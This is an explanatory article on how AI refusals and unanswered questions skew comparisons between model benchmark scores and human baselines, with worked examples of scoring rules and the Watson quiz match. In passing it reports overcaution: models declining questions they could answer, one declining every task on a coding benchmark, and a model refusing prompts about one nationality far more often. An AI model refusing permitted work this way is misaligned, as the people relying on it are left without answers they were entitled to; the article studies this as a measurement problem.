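# How refusals and unanswered questions distort comparisons between AI systems and people

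## Refusals, abstentions and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do, but a score means little on its own because 70% might be poor on one test and remarkable on another. The usual point of comparison is a human baseline, the measured performance of a group of people on the same test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that the people work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

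Claims that AI does "better than experts" usually rest on the difference between the AI's score and the experts' score. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reported for the company Mercor that 12 licensed accountants averaged about 37% on a set of month-end accounting tasks, while Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with five newly certified radiologists on 94 exam questions. The model got 88% right and the radiologists between 65% and 83%. Most objections to scoring would not overturn a 60-point lead, but they might overturn the five-point lead over the best radiologist. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already argued that claims of superhuman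 language understanding lacked adequate grounding, and asked researchers to stop setting up comparisons that favor the machine.

The two percentages don't show how many questions each side left unanswered. An abstention is any case in which a person or system is given a question and, for whatever reason, returns no scorable answer. A refusal is an abstention in which the system declines because of a rule or its training, whether or not it could have answered. Usage varies in the literature. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, treats any refusal to answer as an abstention and also counts partial cases, in which a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess.

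Three measures describe results on a test where some questions go unanswered. Coverage is the share of all questions that received a scorable answer. Selective accuracy, which some sources call precision, is the share of those answers that are correct. Overall accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions, so every abstention counts as wrong. A test-taker who answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a coverage of 80%, a selective accuracy of 75% and an overall accuracy of 60%. Reporting only one of these figures implies a choice about how to treat unanswered questions.

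### Why questions go unanswered

Of all non-answers, an honest "I don't know" reveals the most about ability. A person or system that abstains this way gives no answer when its confidence falls below some threshold. How much the abstention reveals depends on calibration, meaning how well confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers, and the calibration of language models is uneven. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. One version of the small open model Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of math questions and was able to solve 81.8% of them. Although these rates nearly match, 21% of its individual decisions were wrong, and many of the questions it passed on were ones it could have solved. Errors can also fall mostly on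 one side. In *RefusalBench* (2025), which tested models on questions about supplied documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o almost never answered when it should have abstained, but it declined over 60% of the questions it could have answered from the text.

When a test allows people to skip questions, their skips reflect strategy and circumstance as well as what they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice abstained less, even when the advice was wrong and the experimenters rewarded accuracy. Wrong advice adds no knowledge, so the change was in their willingness to answer. People also skip for reasons unrelated to what they know. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked ten participants which of two directions a research project should take next. Participants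 could abstain because they lacked expertise, but also because the question gave too little context or the options were unclear.

Safety refusals are no evidence of either ability or inability. According to 机器之心's *交白卷也排第一？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined all 200 tasks of ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding source code from finished programs. Earlier models had attempted the tasks and completed none. If unanswered tasks count as wrong, both results are zero, but only the earlier models' zero reflects an inability to do the work. A block by a provider's filter before the model can respond is even less informative, because it is not the model's behavior.

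An unparseable reply is one that the scoring software cannot match to any permitted answer. It is evidence about how well a model follows instructions, but only weak evidence about its knowledge. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, one model gave 9 such replies on 38,377 documents and another, Mistral 7B, gave 2,771. Removing them raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by roughly three points. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a program which files refusals under parsing errors will report a formatting problem that does not exist. Refusals can also be counted as ordinary answers. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found that their filter had missed 20 refusals because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the filter searched for a straight one.

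A person who runs out of time did not work fast enough to finish, which matters in some jobs and not in others. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately for roughly this reason. A model may time out only because the server is slow. Giving up is harder to interpret. Someone who quits after an hour of serious effort has probably reached the limit of their ability, but they leave the same blank as someone who quits because the pay is poor, which shows very little about ability. Models do something roughly similar when they leave long questionnaires unfinished. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had models fill in a survey about study habits, and the models that left gaps were missing between 14% and 35% of their answers. According to the study, the most plausible explanation was that models reached limits on memory or output length.

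### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a model and a group of people take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both would score 70% if they had to answer everything. If either skips 20 questions on which it could only guess, it will have 5 fewer correct answers on average, because guessing would have got a quarter of the 20 right.

| Who abstains | Gaps counted as wrong | Gaps dropped |
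|---|---|---|
| Only the model (20 questions) | Model 65%, people 70%: people gain | Model 81%, people 70%: model gains |
| Only the people (20 questions) | Model 70%, people 65%: model gains | Model 70%, people 81%: people gain |
| Both (model 20, people 8) | Model 65%, people 68%: people gain | Model 81%, people 74%: model gains |

The leader changes within every row of the table, even though neither side's knowledge does. Counting unanswered questions as wrong can lower the abstaining side's score but never raise it. When both sides abstain, it hurts whichever side would have gotten more of its skipped questions right. Excluding unanswered questions usually helps the side that abstains more, provided it skips questions that are hard for it.

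That condition doesn't hold for many refusals. If the model in the first row had skipped 20 questions because of a safety rule, and would have gotten 18 of them right, dropping all 20 would leave it with 52 correct out of 80, or 65%. Both scoring rules would then rank it below people who know just as much.

Some current benchmarks count unparseable replies as errors, and others drop them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a document classification study, counts every unparseable reply as an error in its main results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) groups refusals, empty replies and unparseable replies together and drops them all, which hardly matters because they made up only 71 of 102,048 results. The choice matters a little more in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy that also drops unparseable replies. Scoring them as wrong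 would lower Claude Fable 5 from 82.2% to 81.0%. The effect is larger when more answers are missing. In the pilot by Trehan and Chopra, 13 of 108 human responses were abstentions. In the remaining 95, people chose the direction that the project's authors had recommended 61.1% of the time. Over all 108 responses, the figure would be 53.7%. The eight models in the same study, which had no option to abstain, ranged from 45.0% to 67.5% on a stricter version of the measure, so a shift of seven points could move the people past several of them. Trehan and Chopra do not compare the two groups directly, because the models saw each pair of options in both orders and the people saw only one.

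### When dropping a question is harmless

In the example with 100 questions, the model's 70% score after dropping 20 questions matches its score on the full test only if it would have gotten 14 of those 20 right, the same rate as on the rest. More generally, dropping questions doesn't distort a score only if the dropped questions are as hard as the remaining ones for the person or system being scored.

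Statisticians call gaps in data "missing completely at random" when their cause has nothing to do with the question or the answer, as when a connection crashes. Gaps are, confusingly, called "missing at random" when their pattern depends only on things the researcher has recorded, such as the question's topic, so an analysis can adjust for them. They are "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer itself. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulated this last case by deleting wrong answers, which fairly represents someone who skips the questions they would have gotten wrong.

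The same paper lists safety refusals with rate limits and slow connections as causes of completely random gaps, although it also ties safety mechanisms to particular questions. Other studies' observations fit the second description much better. Safety refusals depend on subject matter, which is usually related to difficulty. *JudgeSense* tested models that grade other texts, and on identical prompts one model declined a quarter of the items about relevance while another declined none. Unparseable replies can also follow a pattern, even though they look accidental. *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how earlier messages sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, found that the share of unparseable replies differed between experimental conditions by far more than chance would explain.

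To look for bias, Kashif and colleagues gave three models prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Standard practice would have deleted all 63 refusals before scoring, and with them the clearest difference in how Llama treated the two groups. Scoring the refusals was misleading too, because the tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that Llama refused more often therefore appeared to be treated better. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the scores for completed answers, which seems right for comparisons with people as well.

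When nobody can recover the missing answers, worst-case bounds give the range of possible scores, from the score if every unanswered question is counted as wrong to the score if every one is counted as correct. The range widens as more questions go unanswered and can become too wide to be useful.

### Questions that vanish before scoring

Some unanswered questions don't appear in the results because researchers remove them from the test. For example, Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, tested two OpenAI models on the 2021 and 2023 Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination. They left out questions without images and questions on which the radiologists who wrote the answer key could not agree. They also left out two questions because OpenAI's interface rejected the images as possibly unsafe. The model with image input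 answered 62 of the remaining 139 questions correctly, or 45%.

Restoring the two missing questions would put the score between 44.0% and 45.4%, so their absence makes almost no difference. Excluding disputed questions could matter more, since questions that split a panel of specialists are probably harder than average. The final score also does not show how the researchers handled refusals. They told the models in the prompt to choose an answer even when unsure, and if a model still refused, they entered the question again until it answered. This is a sensible way to find out what a model knows, but it does not show how often a doctor using the model would have gotten no answer.

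The study had no human group and its models are long obsolete. A follow-up, *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025), no longer listed rejected images among the exclusions, and its best model reached 72%. The 2026 comparison by Miki and colleagues added a human baseline, but the five radiologists reconstructed their exam answers from memory or notes three months after the exam, and worked out afresh any they had forgotten. The group also included only people who had passed.

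### Three questions a comparison might ask

How researchers should treat a missing answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. For comparisons of what each side knows, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what someone did on a test, and competence, what they are able to do. A safety refusal is a failure of performance that leaves competence unmeasured. Researchers who want to measure competence can require an answer from both sides or test a helpful-only model, which a developer trains without safety refusals for internal use. Otherwise they have to report bounds on competence.

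The aim might instead be to compare how reliable each side's answers are when it gives them. Selective accuracy, which leaves out unanswered questions, is then the relevant score, but only if coverage is reported with it, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%.

A comparison might instead measure how useful the model and the people are in practice. Counting refusals and blanks as failures, whatever their cause, is then closer to the truth, because someone who needed an answer and didn't get one isn't helped by the model's ability to give it. But scoring unanswered questions the same as wrong answers is still not quite right, because a wrong answer can do more damage. A doctor can order another test if the first is inconclusive, but may treat the wrong disease if the result is wrong. How much worse an error is than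 a missing answer varies between workplaces, and Burnell and colleagues say that benchmarks are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

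## Ways to score unanswered questions

The scoring methods are easiest to compare on a single set of answers. On a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, the people answer 70 and get 63 right, and the model answers 95 and gets 76 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 7 | 30 | 70% | 90% | 63% |
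| Model | 76 | 19 | 5 | 95% | 80% | 76% |

The model scores 13 points higher than the people on overall accuracy but 10 points lower on selective accuracy. Most of the other scores require only the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions. Diagnostic researchers record similar counts in a 3×2 table.

The two percentages disagree because overall accuracy is coverage multiplied by selective accuracy. Write c for coverage and s for selective accuracy, with P for the people and M for the model. The people lead on selective accuracy if s_P/s_M is greater than 1. The model leads on overall accuracy if c_M × s_M is greater than c_P × s_P, which is the same as saying that s_P/s_M is less than c_M/c_P. So the leader changes whenever

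1 < s_P/s_M < c_M/c_P.

In words, the people are more accurate when they answer, but the model's advantage in coverage is larger than the people's advantage in accuracy. Here the people are 1.125 times as accurate, and the model answers 1.36 times as many questions. Even if the people had gotten all 70 of their answers right, they would have trailed 70 to 76 on overall accuracy. If the two sides had equal coverage, c_M/c_P would be 1, and the two measures would always agree about who was ahead.

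### Chance credit and worst-case bounds

Someone who leaves a four-option question blank gives up a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer. A simple correction adds the number of right answers that random guessing would be expected to produce on the unanswered questions. The corrected score is R + U/k, where R is the number of right answers, U the number of unanswered questions and k the number of options. The people, with 63 right answers and 30 unanswered questions, get 63 + 30/4 = 70.5. The model, with 76 right and 5 unanswered, gets 76 + 5/4 = 77.25, so its lead shrinks from 13 points to 6.75.

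This correction gives a person who leaves blanks the same expected score as an equally knowledgeable person who guesses blindly. It probably still undervalues people's blanks, because someone who can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly rather than 25%. On questions without options, a blind guess is almost never right, so the credit falls to roughly zero and the score is overall accuracy again.

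Worst-case bounds run from R, which counts every unanswered question as wrong, to R + U, which counts every one as right. The range is 63 to 93 for the people and 76 to 81 for the model. Because the model's range lies inside the people's, the counts alone can't show whether the people or the model would have done better if both had answered every question.

The bounds show what a reader would have to believe to favor either side. The model leads if the people would have gotten fewer than 13 of their 30 skipped questions right (43%), and the people lead if they would have gotten more than 18 right (60%), regardless of how the model would have done on the five it skipped. Blind guessing would give the people 25%, and they got 90% of the questions they answered right, so both outcomes are possible. If they skipped mainly because they didn't know the answers, a figure below 43% is easy to believe.

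### Penalties for wrong answers

Overall accuracy gives a wrong answer and a blank the same mark, so a test-taker who wants a high score should always guess. A penalty for wrong answers removes that incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is better than a blank only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

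If t is this confidence threshold, the penalty is λ = t/(1 − t). An examiner who wants answers only from people who are at least 75% sure should therefore take off 3 points for each mistake. The table shows how the example changes as the penalty rises.

| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63 | 76 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 60.7 | 69.7 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 56 | 57 |
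| 0.52 | 1.08 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 42 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 | −95 |

The scores are equal when 63 − 7λ = 76 − 19λ, which gives a penalty of 13/12, or about 1.08, and a threshold of 0.52. The model gave 25 more answers than the people, with 13 more right and 12 more wrong. Extra answers that are right 52% of the time (13/25) raise the score only when the threshold is below 0.52. In general, the break-even threshold is the difference in right answers divided by the difference in answers given. If the model had got more answers right and made fewer mistakes in total than the people, no penalty could have put the people ahead.

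Setting t = 1/k gives the classical correction for guessing, or formula scoring, which exams have long used. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 1/(k − 1), so a blind guess scores zero on average. With four options, for example, a blind guess gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time.

This correction always ranks test-takers in the same order as the chance credit. To see why, let W be the number of wrong answers, multiply the penalty score by 1 − t, and add t points for every question on the test. Neither step changes the order. The result is

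(1 − t)R − tW + t(R + W + U) = R + tU.

So deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake is the same rule as giving t points for a blank, but on a different scale. When t is 1/4, the formula gives the same 70.5 and 77.25 as before.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version of the scale. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing. The total is the number of answers multiplied by (s − t), where s is the share of answers that are right. This makes it easy to compare any test-taker with one who never answers and so scores zero. With t at 0.85, the people in the example score 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 and the model scores 95 × −0.05 = −4.75, so a user with that threshold would do better to ignore the model.

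Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers from the open model Qwen3-14B to release. On one set of trivia questions, it released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On another set, NQ-Open, it also beat the filter but scored below a system that never answered.

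Penalty scoring is fair only if both sides know the penalty and act on it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model with that record averages about minus nine points per question. People given the same warning may well become more cautious, and the score would then partly measure who acted on the warning. Adding a penalty afterwards would be even less fair if one side had been told to attempt every question.

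Training had much more effect than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate versions of a small model with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call reinforced hesitation. On medical exam questions, the version trained with a penalty of 1 answered 54% of questions and got 59% of those right. The version trained with a penalty of 5, which implies a threshold of 83%, answered only 7% and got 87% of those right.

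### Risk-coverage curves

No single penalty suits every use of a system. If a system attaches a confidence level to each answer, researchers can score it at every threshold at once. They calculate the error rate for its most confident 1% of answers, then its most confident 2%, and so on. Researchers usually call this error rate the risk, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. Risk equals 1 minus selective accuracy, and plotting it against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. IBM drew a similar curve for its quiz-playing system Watson, with precision in place of risk.

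If r(c) is the risk at coverage c, the area under the risk-coverage curve is the integral of r(c) from 0 to 1. This is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The area depends on both how accurate the system is and how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a system that would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all has an area of about 0.02 if its 20 errors are its 20 least confident answers, but 0.20 if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The average also includes levels of coverage that no user would choose.

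A system can have a good curve and still abstain poorly when it has to decide for itself which questions to skip. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used a mirror image of this measure, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. They asked models to rate each task before attempting it, for instance by the effort it would take. The ratings from Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and several open models predicted their failures reasonably well, but these models seldom abstained when they should have.

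Human baselines usually provide a single point rather than a curve, because most record only the answers people chose to give. To draw a curve, researchers would need an answer and a confidence rating for every question, including those people would rather skip.

Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with models trained to abstain, each of which also has one fixed level of coverage. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, so the first isn't necessarily more reliable. To solve this, they compare the two at equal coverage by moving the threshold of whichever system has an adjustable one.

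The same approach works if the model is limited to the number of questions people answered. In the example, the model would withhold its 25 least confident answers, leaving 70 on each side. People made 7 mistakes and the model made 19, so at least 12 of the withheld answers would have to be wrong for the model to match them. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, only about 5 would be wrong, and it would stay at 80% against the people's 90%. The result therefore depends on how many of the model's least confident answers were wrong, which the table of counts does not show.

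Even at equal coverage, a lower error rate can come from knowing more or from choosing better what to skip. Zhang and colleagues separate these two sources exactly. For methods that start from the same model, the risk at coverage c is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and G_dis is the share of skipped questions that it would have gotten wrong. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. For TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, the starting model got 84.3% of the skipped questions wrong. With a good confidence estimate attached to the starting model instead, the share was 84.6%. At equal coverage, the trained model made fewer errors mostly because its answers had improved, and hardly at all because it was better at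 abstaining.

For the people in the example, r₀ is unknown. If they would have gotten 10 of their 30 skipped questions right, r₀ would be 27%, G_dis would be 67%, and the formula would give their actual error rate of 10%. A group that knew more but was worse at choosing which questions to skip could have the same 10% error rate, and the two groups would look the same in a comparison at equal coverage.

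### Questions that both sides answered

Equal coverage does not mean the same questions. The people's 70 questions and the model's 70 most confident ones might have only 40 in common. An obvious remedy is to score both sides only on the questions that both answered. Suppose that in the example the model answered every question that the people did, with these results:

| | The 70 questions people answered | The 30 questions people skipped |
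|---|---|---|
| People | 63 right, 7 wrong | No answers |
| Model | 66 right, 4 wrong | 10 right, 15 wrong, 5 unanswered |

The model leads 94% to 90% on the 70 shared questions. It trailed by 10 points on selective accuracy only because it had also attempted harder questions. With the same total of 76 right answers, the model could also have answered as few as 51 of the shared questions correctly and trailed 73% to 90%.

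Scoring only the shared questions is fair in that both sides face the same test, but the people determine which questions are on it by leaving others unanswered. Fifteen of the model's 19 mistakes are on questions the people didn't answer, so anyone relying on its 94% score on the shared questions would expect too much of it on the rest. The shared score also leaves out the 30 questions the people didn't answer, ten of which the model got right.

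Comparing scores only on questions that everyone answered becomes harder as the group grows. If ten people each independently skip a random 30% of the questions, only about 3 questions in 100 will have an answer from all ten. Researchers can instead compare the model with each person separately, on the questions that person answered, and average the results. However, the model is then scored on the easiest questions when it is compared with the people who skip the most.

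### Filling in the missing answers

Imputation means replacing each missing answer with an estimate of what it would have been. Several of the scores above are simple forms of it. Overall accuracy counts every missing answer as wrong, and the chance credit counts each one as a quarter of a right answer. Dropping the unanswered questions gives the same percentage as applying the test-taker's success rate on the answered questions to them, since 63 + 30 × 0.9 = 90.

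More careful imputation uses what researchers know about each question. Suppose that 50 of the questions are on an easy topic and 50 on a hard one. The people answered all the easy questions and got 48 right, but they answered only 20 of the hard ones and got 15 right, or 75%. Applying that rate to their 30 unanswered hard questions raises their score from 63 to an estimated 85.5. The model also got 48 of the easy questions right, and it got 28 of the 45 hard ones it attempted. Filling its five gaps at that rate gives 79.1, about six points below the people.

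This estimate is sound only if the answers are missing at random after adjusting for topic, meaning that the hard questions people skipped were no harder for them than the hard ones they tried. That assumption fails if people skipped questions they didn't know the answer to, and the model's results suggest that they may have. The model was right on 18 of the 20 hard questions that people tried, but on only 10 of the 25 hard questions that it answered and they skipped.

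The 75% rate is therefore probably too high, though nobody can say by how much. A sensible next step is to lower the assumed rate until the result changes. The people's lead disappears at a rate of about 54% on the skipped questions, and readers can judge whether the true rate was likely to be higher. Using the model's success on each question to fill in the people's answers would be a mistake, because questions that are hard for a model may be easy for a person, and the comparison is meant to detect such differences.

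Filling in each unanswered question with one fixed value also makes a score look more certain than it is. Statisticians often use multiple imputation instead, filling in the missing answers many times with random draws from the estimated probabilities to see how much the score varies. That variation doesn't account for the possibility that the estimated probabilities are wrong.

### Testing whether the gaps are random

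The most direct way to test whether a test-taker skipped questions at random is to obtain the missing answers. If it did, it should do as well on those questions as on the rest. Mohamadi and colleagues came close to this with their reinforced-hesitation models. One version, trained with no penalty, almost never abstained, so they could check its results on the problems that the more cautious versions declined.

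On 2,538 competition math problems, the version with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers mostly abstained from 154. The always-answering version got 33.6% of those 154 right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems. That 55-point gap rules out random skipping, so dropping the unanswered problems makes the cautious version look better than it is, with an accuracy of about 93% on the problems it answered. But counting all the unanswered problems as wrong would be too harsh, because a model with the same starting point solved a third of them.

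With a higher penalty, abstentions were a much poorer guide to ability. The version with a penalty of 10 mostly abstained on 878 problems, and the always-answering version got 75.2% of those right. Scoring by overall accuracy would count all 878 as failures, including about 660 that a differently trained copy could solve. The method is limited because it uses the always-answering version as a substitute for the cautious one, and training with a penalty may have changed which problems the cautious version could solve.

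Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the same models on a set of hard tasks under two rules, one requiring an answer to every question and the other allowing models to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini got 38.5% right when it had to answer everything and 44.8% of the questions it chose to answer right when it could abstain. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 28.2% and 32.2%. If the models had abstained at random, each model's two figures would have been roughly equal, so both were skipping questions that were harder for them. Gemini 3.0 Flash's score barely changed, from 52.4% to 52.5%, probably because it hardly ever abstained. The same comparison would work with people if, after the main test, an experimenter asked them for their best guess on each question they had skipped.

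When missing answers can't be recovered, researchers can still check whether they are more common in some conditions than in others. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) asked eight models to decide cases by fixed rules, such as whether a loan applicant's credit score was high enough. Each case included either an emotional plea or a neutral passage of similar length. About 4% of the 17,280 replies were missing because of malformed output or connection errors. For each model with missing replies, Chun and Elkins used a chi-square test, which compares the number missing in each condition with the number expected if the condition made no difference.

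Their counts show why the total number of gaps matters less than the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B was missing the most replies, 400 out of 2,160, but they were split almost evenly, with 201 in the emotional condition and 199 in the neutral one. Mistral 7B was missing only 205, but 134 of those were in the neutral condition and 71 in the emotional one, which chance would very rarely produce. (The paper's text gives higher percentages for Mistral than these counts imply, though in the same direction.)

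Mistral was also the only model whose decisions seemed to shift with the emotional plea, by 2.6 percentage points toward refusing the request. Chun and Elkins calculated that the 63 extra missing replies in the neutral condition could account for a shift of up to 5.8 points, so they called the finding suggestive, not confirmed. They were right to be cautious, but the true worst case is larger, because they calculated the 5.8 points by assuming that the other 71 missing replies in each condition cancel out. If every missing reply could have gone either way, the possible shifts span about 19 points.

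This kind of test is of limited use for comparing people with AI. In the example, it would show that 30 gaps are significantly more than 5, which is already obvious. An even split does not prove that gaps are harmless, since Llama could have failed on the hardest cases in both conditions. It is more informative to test whether gaps depend on features of the questions, such as topic, length or how often the other side got them right.

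Uneven refusals can have more than one cause. Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused more prompts about North Koreans than about Americans, but they point out that the prompts may have set off a rule about sanctions rather than a bias about nationality. The missing answers are non-random either way, but the two explanations suggest different guesses about what the model would otherwise have answered.

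Another approach is to repeat the analysis under different rules and see whether the conclusion holds. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *GYROval* for a benchmark that ranks 20 models by the cultural values their choices express. They tested whether the ranking stayed the same across changes in role, topic, language and sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. They ran 48 versions of the analysis, but only some concerned refusals. The others varied choices such as whether to keep a duplicated question.

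The main analysis dropped refusals and unreadable replies, which made up 1.8% of the English data. An alternative analysis filled the gaps with the most common answer for each item. This changed the measure of agreement by at most 0.0051. That is reassuring about the ranking, but changing the rule can't have much effect when so few answers are missing. In the 100-question example, where the people left 30% unanswered, the same change of rule changes the winner.

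The fill also left the most systematic gaps empty. It replaced 1,518 of the 2,658 missing replies. The remaining 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model produced no usable reply in any of its 30 attempts (38 × 30 = 1,140), so there was evidently no common answer to copy. All 38 cases came from four of the 20 models. GYROval has no right answers and no human baseline, so its result can't be carried over to comparisons of accuracy, but any benchmark that fills gaps from a model's other attempts at the same question would have the same problem.

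### What each score assumes an abstention is worth

Nearly all these scores have the form R + vU, where R is the share of questions answered correctly, U is the share left unanswered, and v is the value of an abstention on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right one is worth 1. Zhang and colleagues make this point about three common measures. For overall accuracy, v is 0. For the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions, v is 1 because only mistakes count against the system. For right answers minus wrong answers, v is 0.5. The table adds the other scores and gives every result on the same scale.

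| Score | Value of an abstention | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 63 | 76 |
| Chance credit, or correction for guessing | 1/4 | 70.5 | 77.25 |
| Right minus wrong answers | 1/2 | 78 | 78.5 |
| Penalty of t/(1 − t) | t | 63 + 30t | 76 + 5t |
| Hallucination rate, subtracted from 100 | 1 | 93 | 81 |
| Worst-case bounds | Anything from 0 to 1 | 63 to 93 | 76 to 81 |
| Imputation by topic | Estimated chance of a right answer | 85.5 | 79.1 |
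| Selective accuracy | The test-taker's own selective accuracy | 90 | 80 |

The model leads on every score that values an abstention below 0.52, and the people lead on every score that gives both groups' abstentions the same value above 0.52. A single study can score refusals in more than one way. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals as correct on a test about disinformation and dropped them on three other tests, including one of medical knowledge. The choice could affect the medical results, because the original version of Llama 70B refused 633 times on that test and the version trained to be warmer refused 50 times.

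Selective accuracy is unusual because it gives more credit for each skipped question to the side that was more accurate on the questions it answered. In the example, a question the people skip is worth 0.9 of a right answer, and a question the model skips is worth 0.8.

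## Quiz contests in which people and machines both choose when to answer

In most comparisons, researchers decide after the test what an unanswered question is worth. A quiz contest with a penalty for wrong answers settles this beforehand, and both the people and the machine know the rules. The best-documented case is Watson, a question-answering system that IBM began building in 2007 to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* In February 2011 it played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the show's two best players ever. Watson won with 77,147 points to Jennings's 24,000 and Rutter's 21,600, according to Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*

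Three contestants read each clue while the host reads it aloud. When the host finishes, a light comes on and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. Pressing too early disables that contestant's buzzer for half a second. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, a wrong answer subtracts the same amount and lets the others try, and not answering leaves the score unchanged. A player who wants the highest expected score should therefore buzz when at least 50% sure. Watson's default threshold was close to that.

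Contestants can't abstain on a few clues. Three "Daily Doubles" are hidden on the boards, and whoever picks one has to bet on it and answer it alone. All three contestants then bet on a last clue, Final Jeopardy. Watson made its most famous mistake in that round, when it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Its confidence was only 14%, and it would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue. The 14% figure comes from a talk by the project's leader, David Ferrucci, reported in *Watson’s Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011).

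IBM and the show's producers also agreed to exclude two kinds of clue that contestants normally face. One kind uses pictures, sound or video, such as a photograph of a bomber to identify. The other needs a spoken explanation from the host, for example that "Vain" is made up of two states' postal codes (Virginia and Indiana). Excluding these clues has much the same effect as dropping questions that only the machine would have left blank, so Watson's results apply to a version of the game without some of the clues that are hardest for a computer.

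### Precision and percentage answered

Before Watson played anyone, IBM needed to know whether the system was good enough. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) plotted Watson's precision (selective accuracy) against the percentage of clues it answered (coverage). This is a risk-coverage curve turned upside down, with one point for each confidence threshold.

They illustrated the plot with two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40% of clues right if it answered everything. One has perfect confidence estimates, so it is always surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. If it answers only the 50 clues out of 100 that it is surest of, those include all 40 it would get right, so its precision is 80%. The other system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its precision is 40% however many clues it answers.

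An older IBM system, adapted to Jeopardy! in four weeks, had 47% precision when it answered only the 5% of clues it was most confident about, and 13% when it answered every clue. By the end of 2008, Watson could answer 70% of clues with about 70% precision. By 2010, its precision at the same coverage was about 85%.

For the human baseline, Ferrucci and colleagues used records of nearly 2,000 past games and plotted one point for the winner of each. Winners typically answered between 40% and 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. During the 74 consecutive games he won in 2004, Jennings answered 62% of clues on average and got 92% of those right. Multiplying the two figures gives him an overall accuracy of 57%. The same calculation for Watson in 2010 gives just under 60%, which makes Watson look slightly better than Jennings, the most successful champion in the show's history.

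### Losing the race to the buzzer

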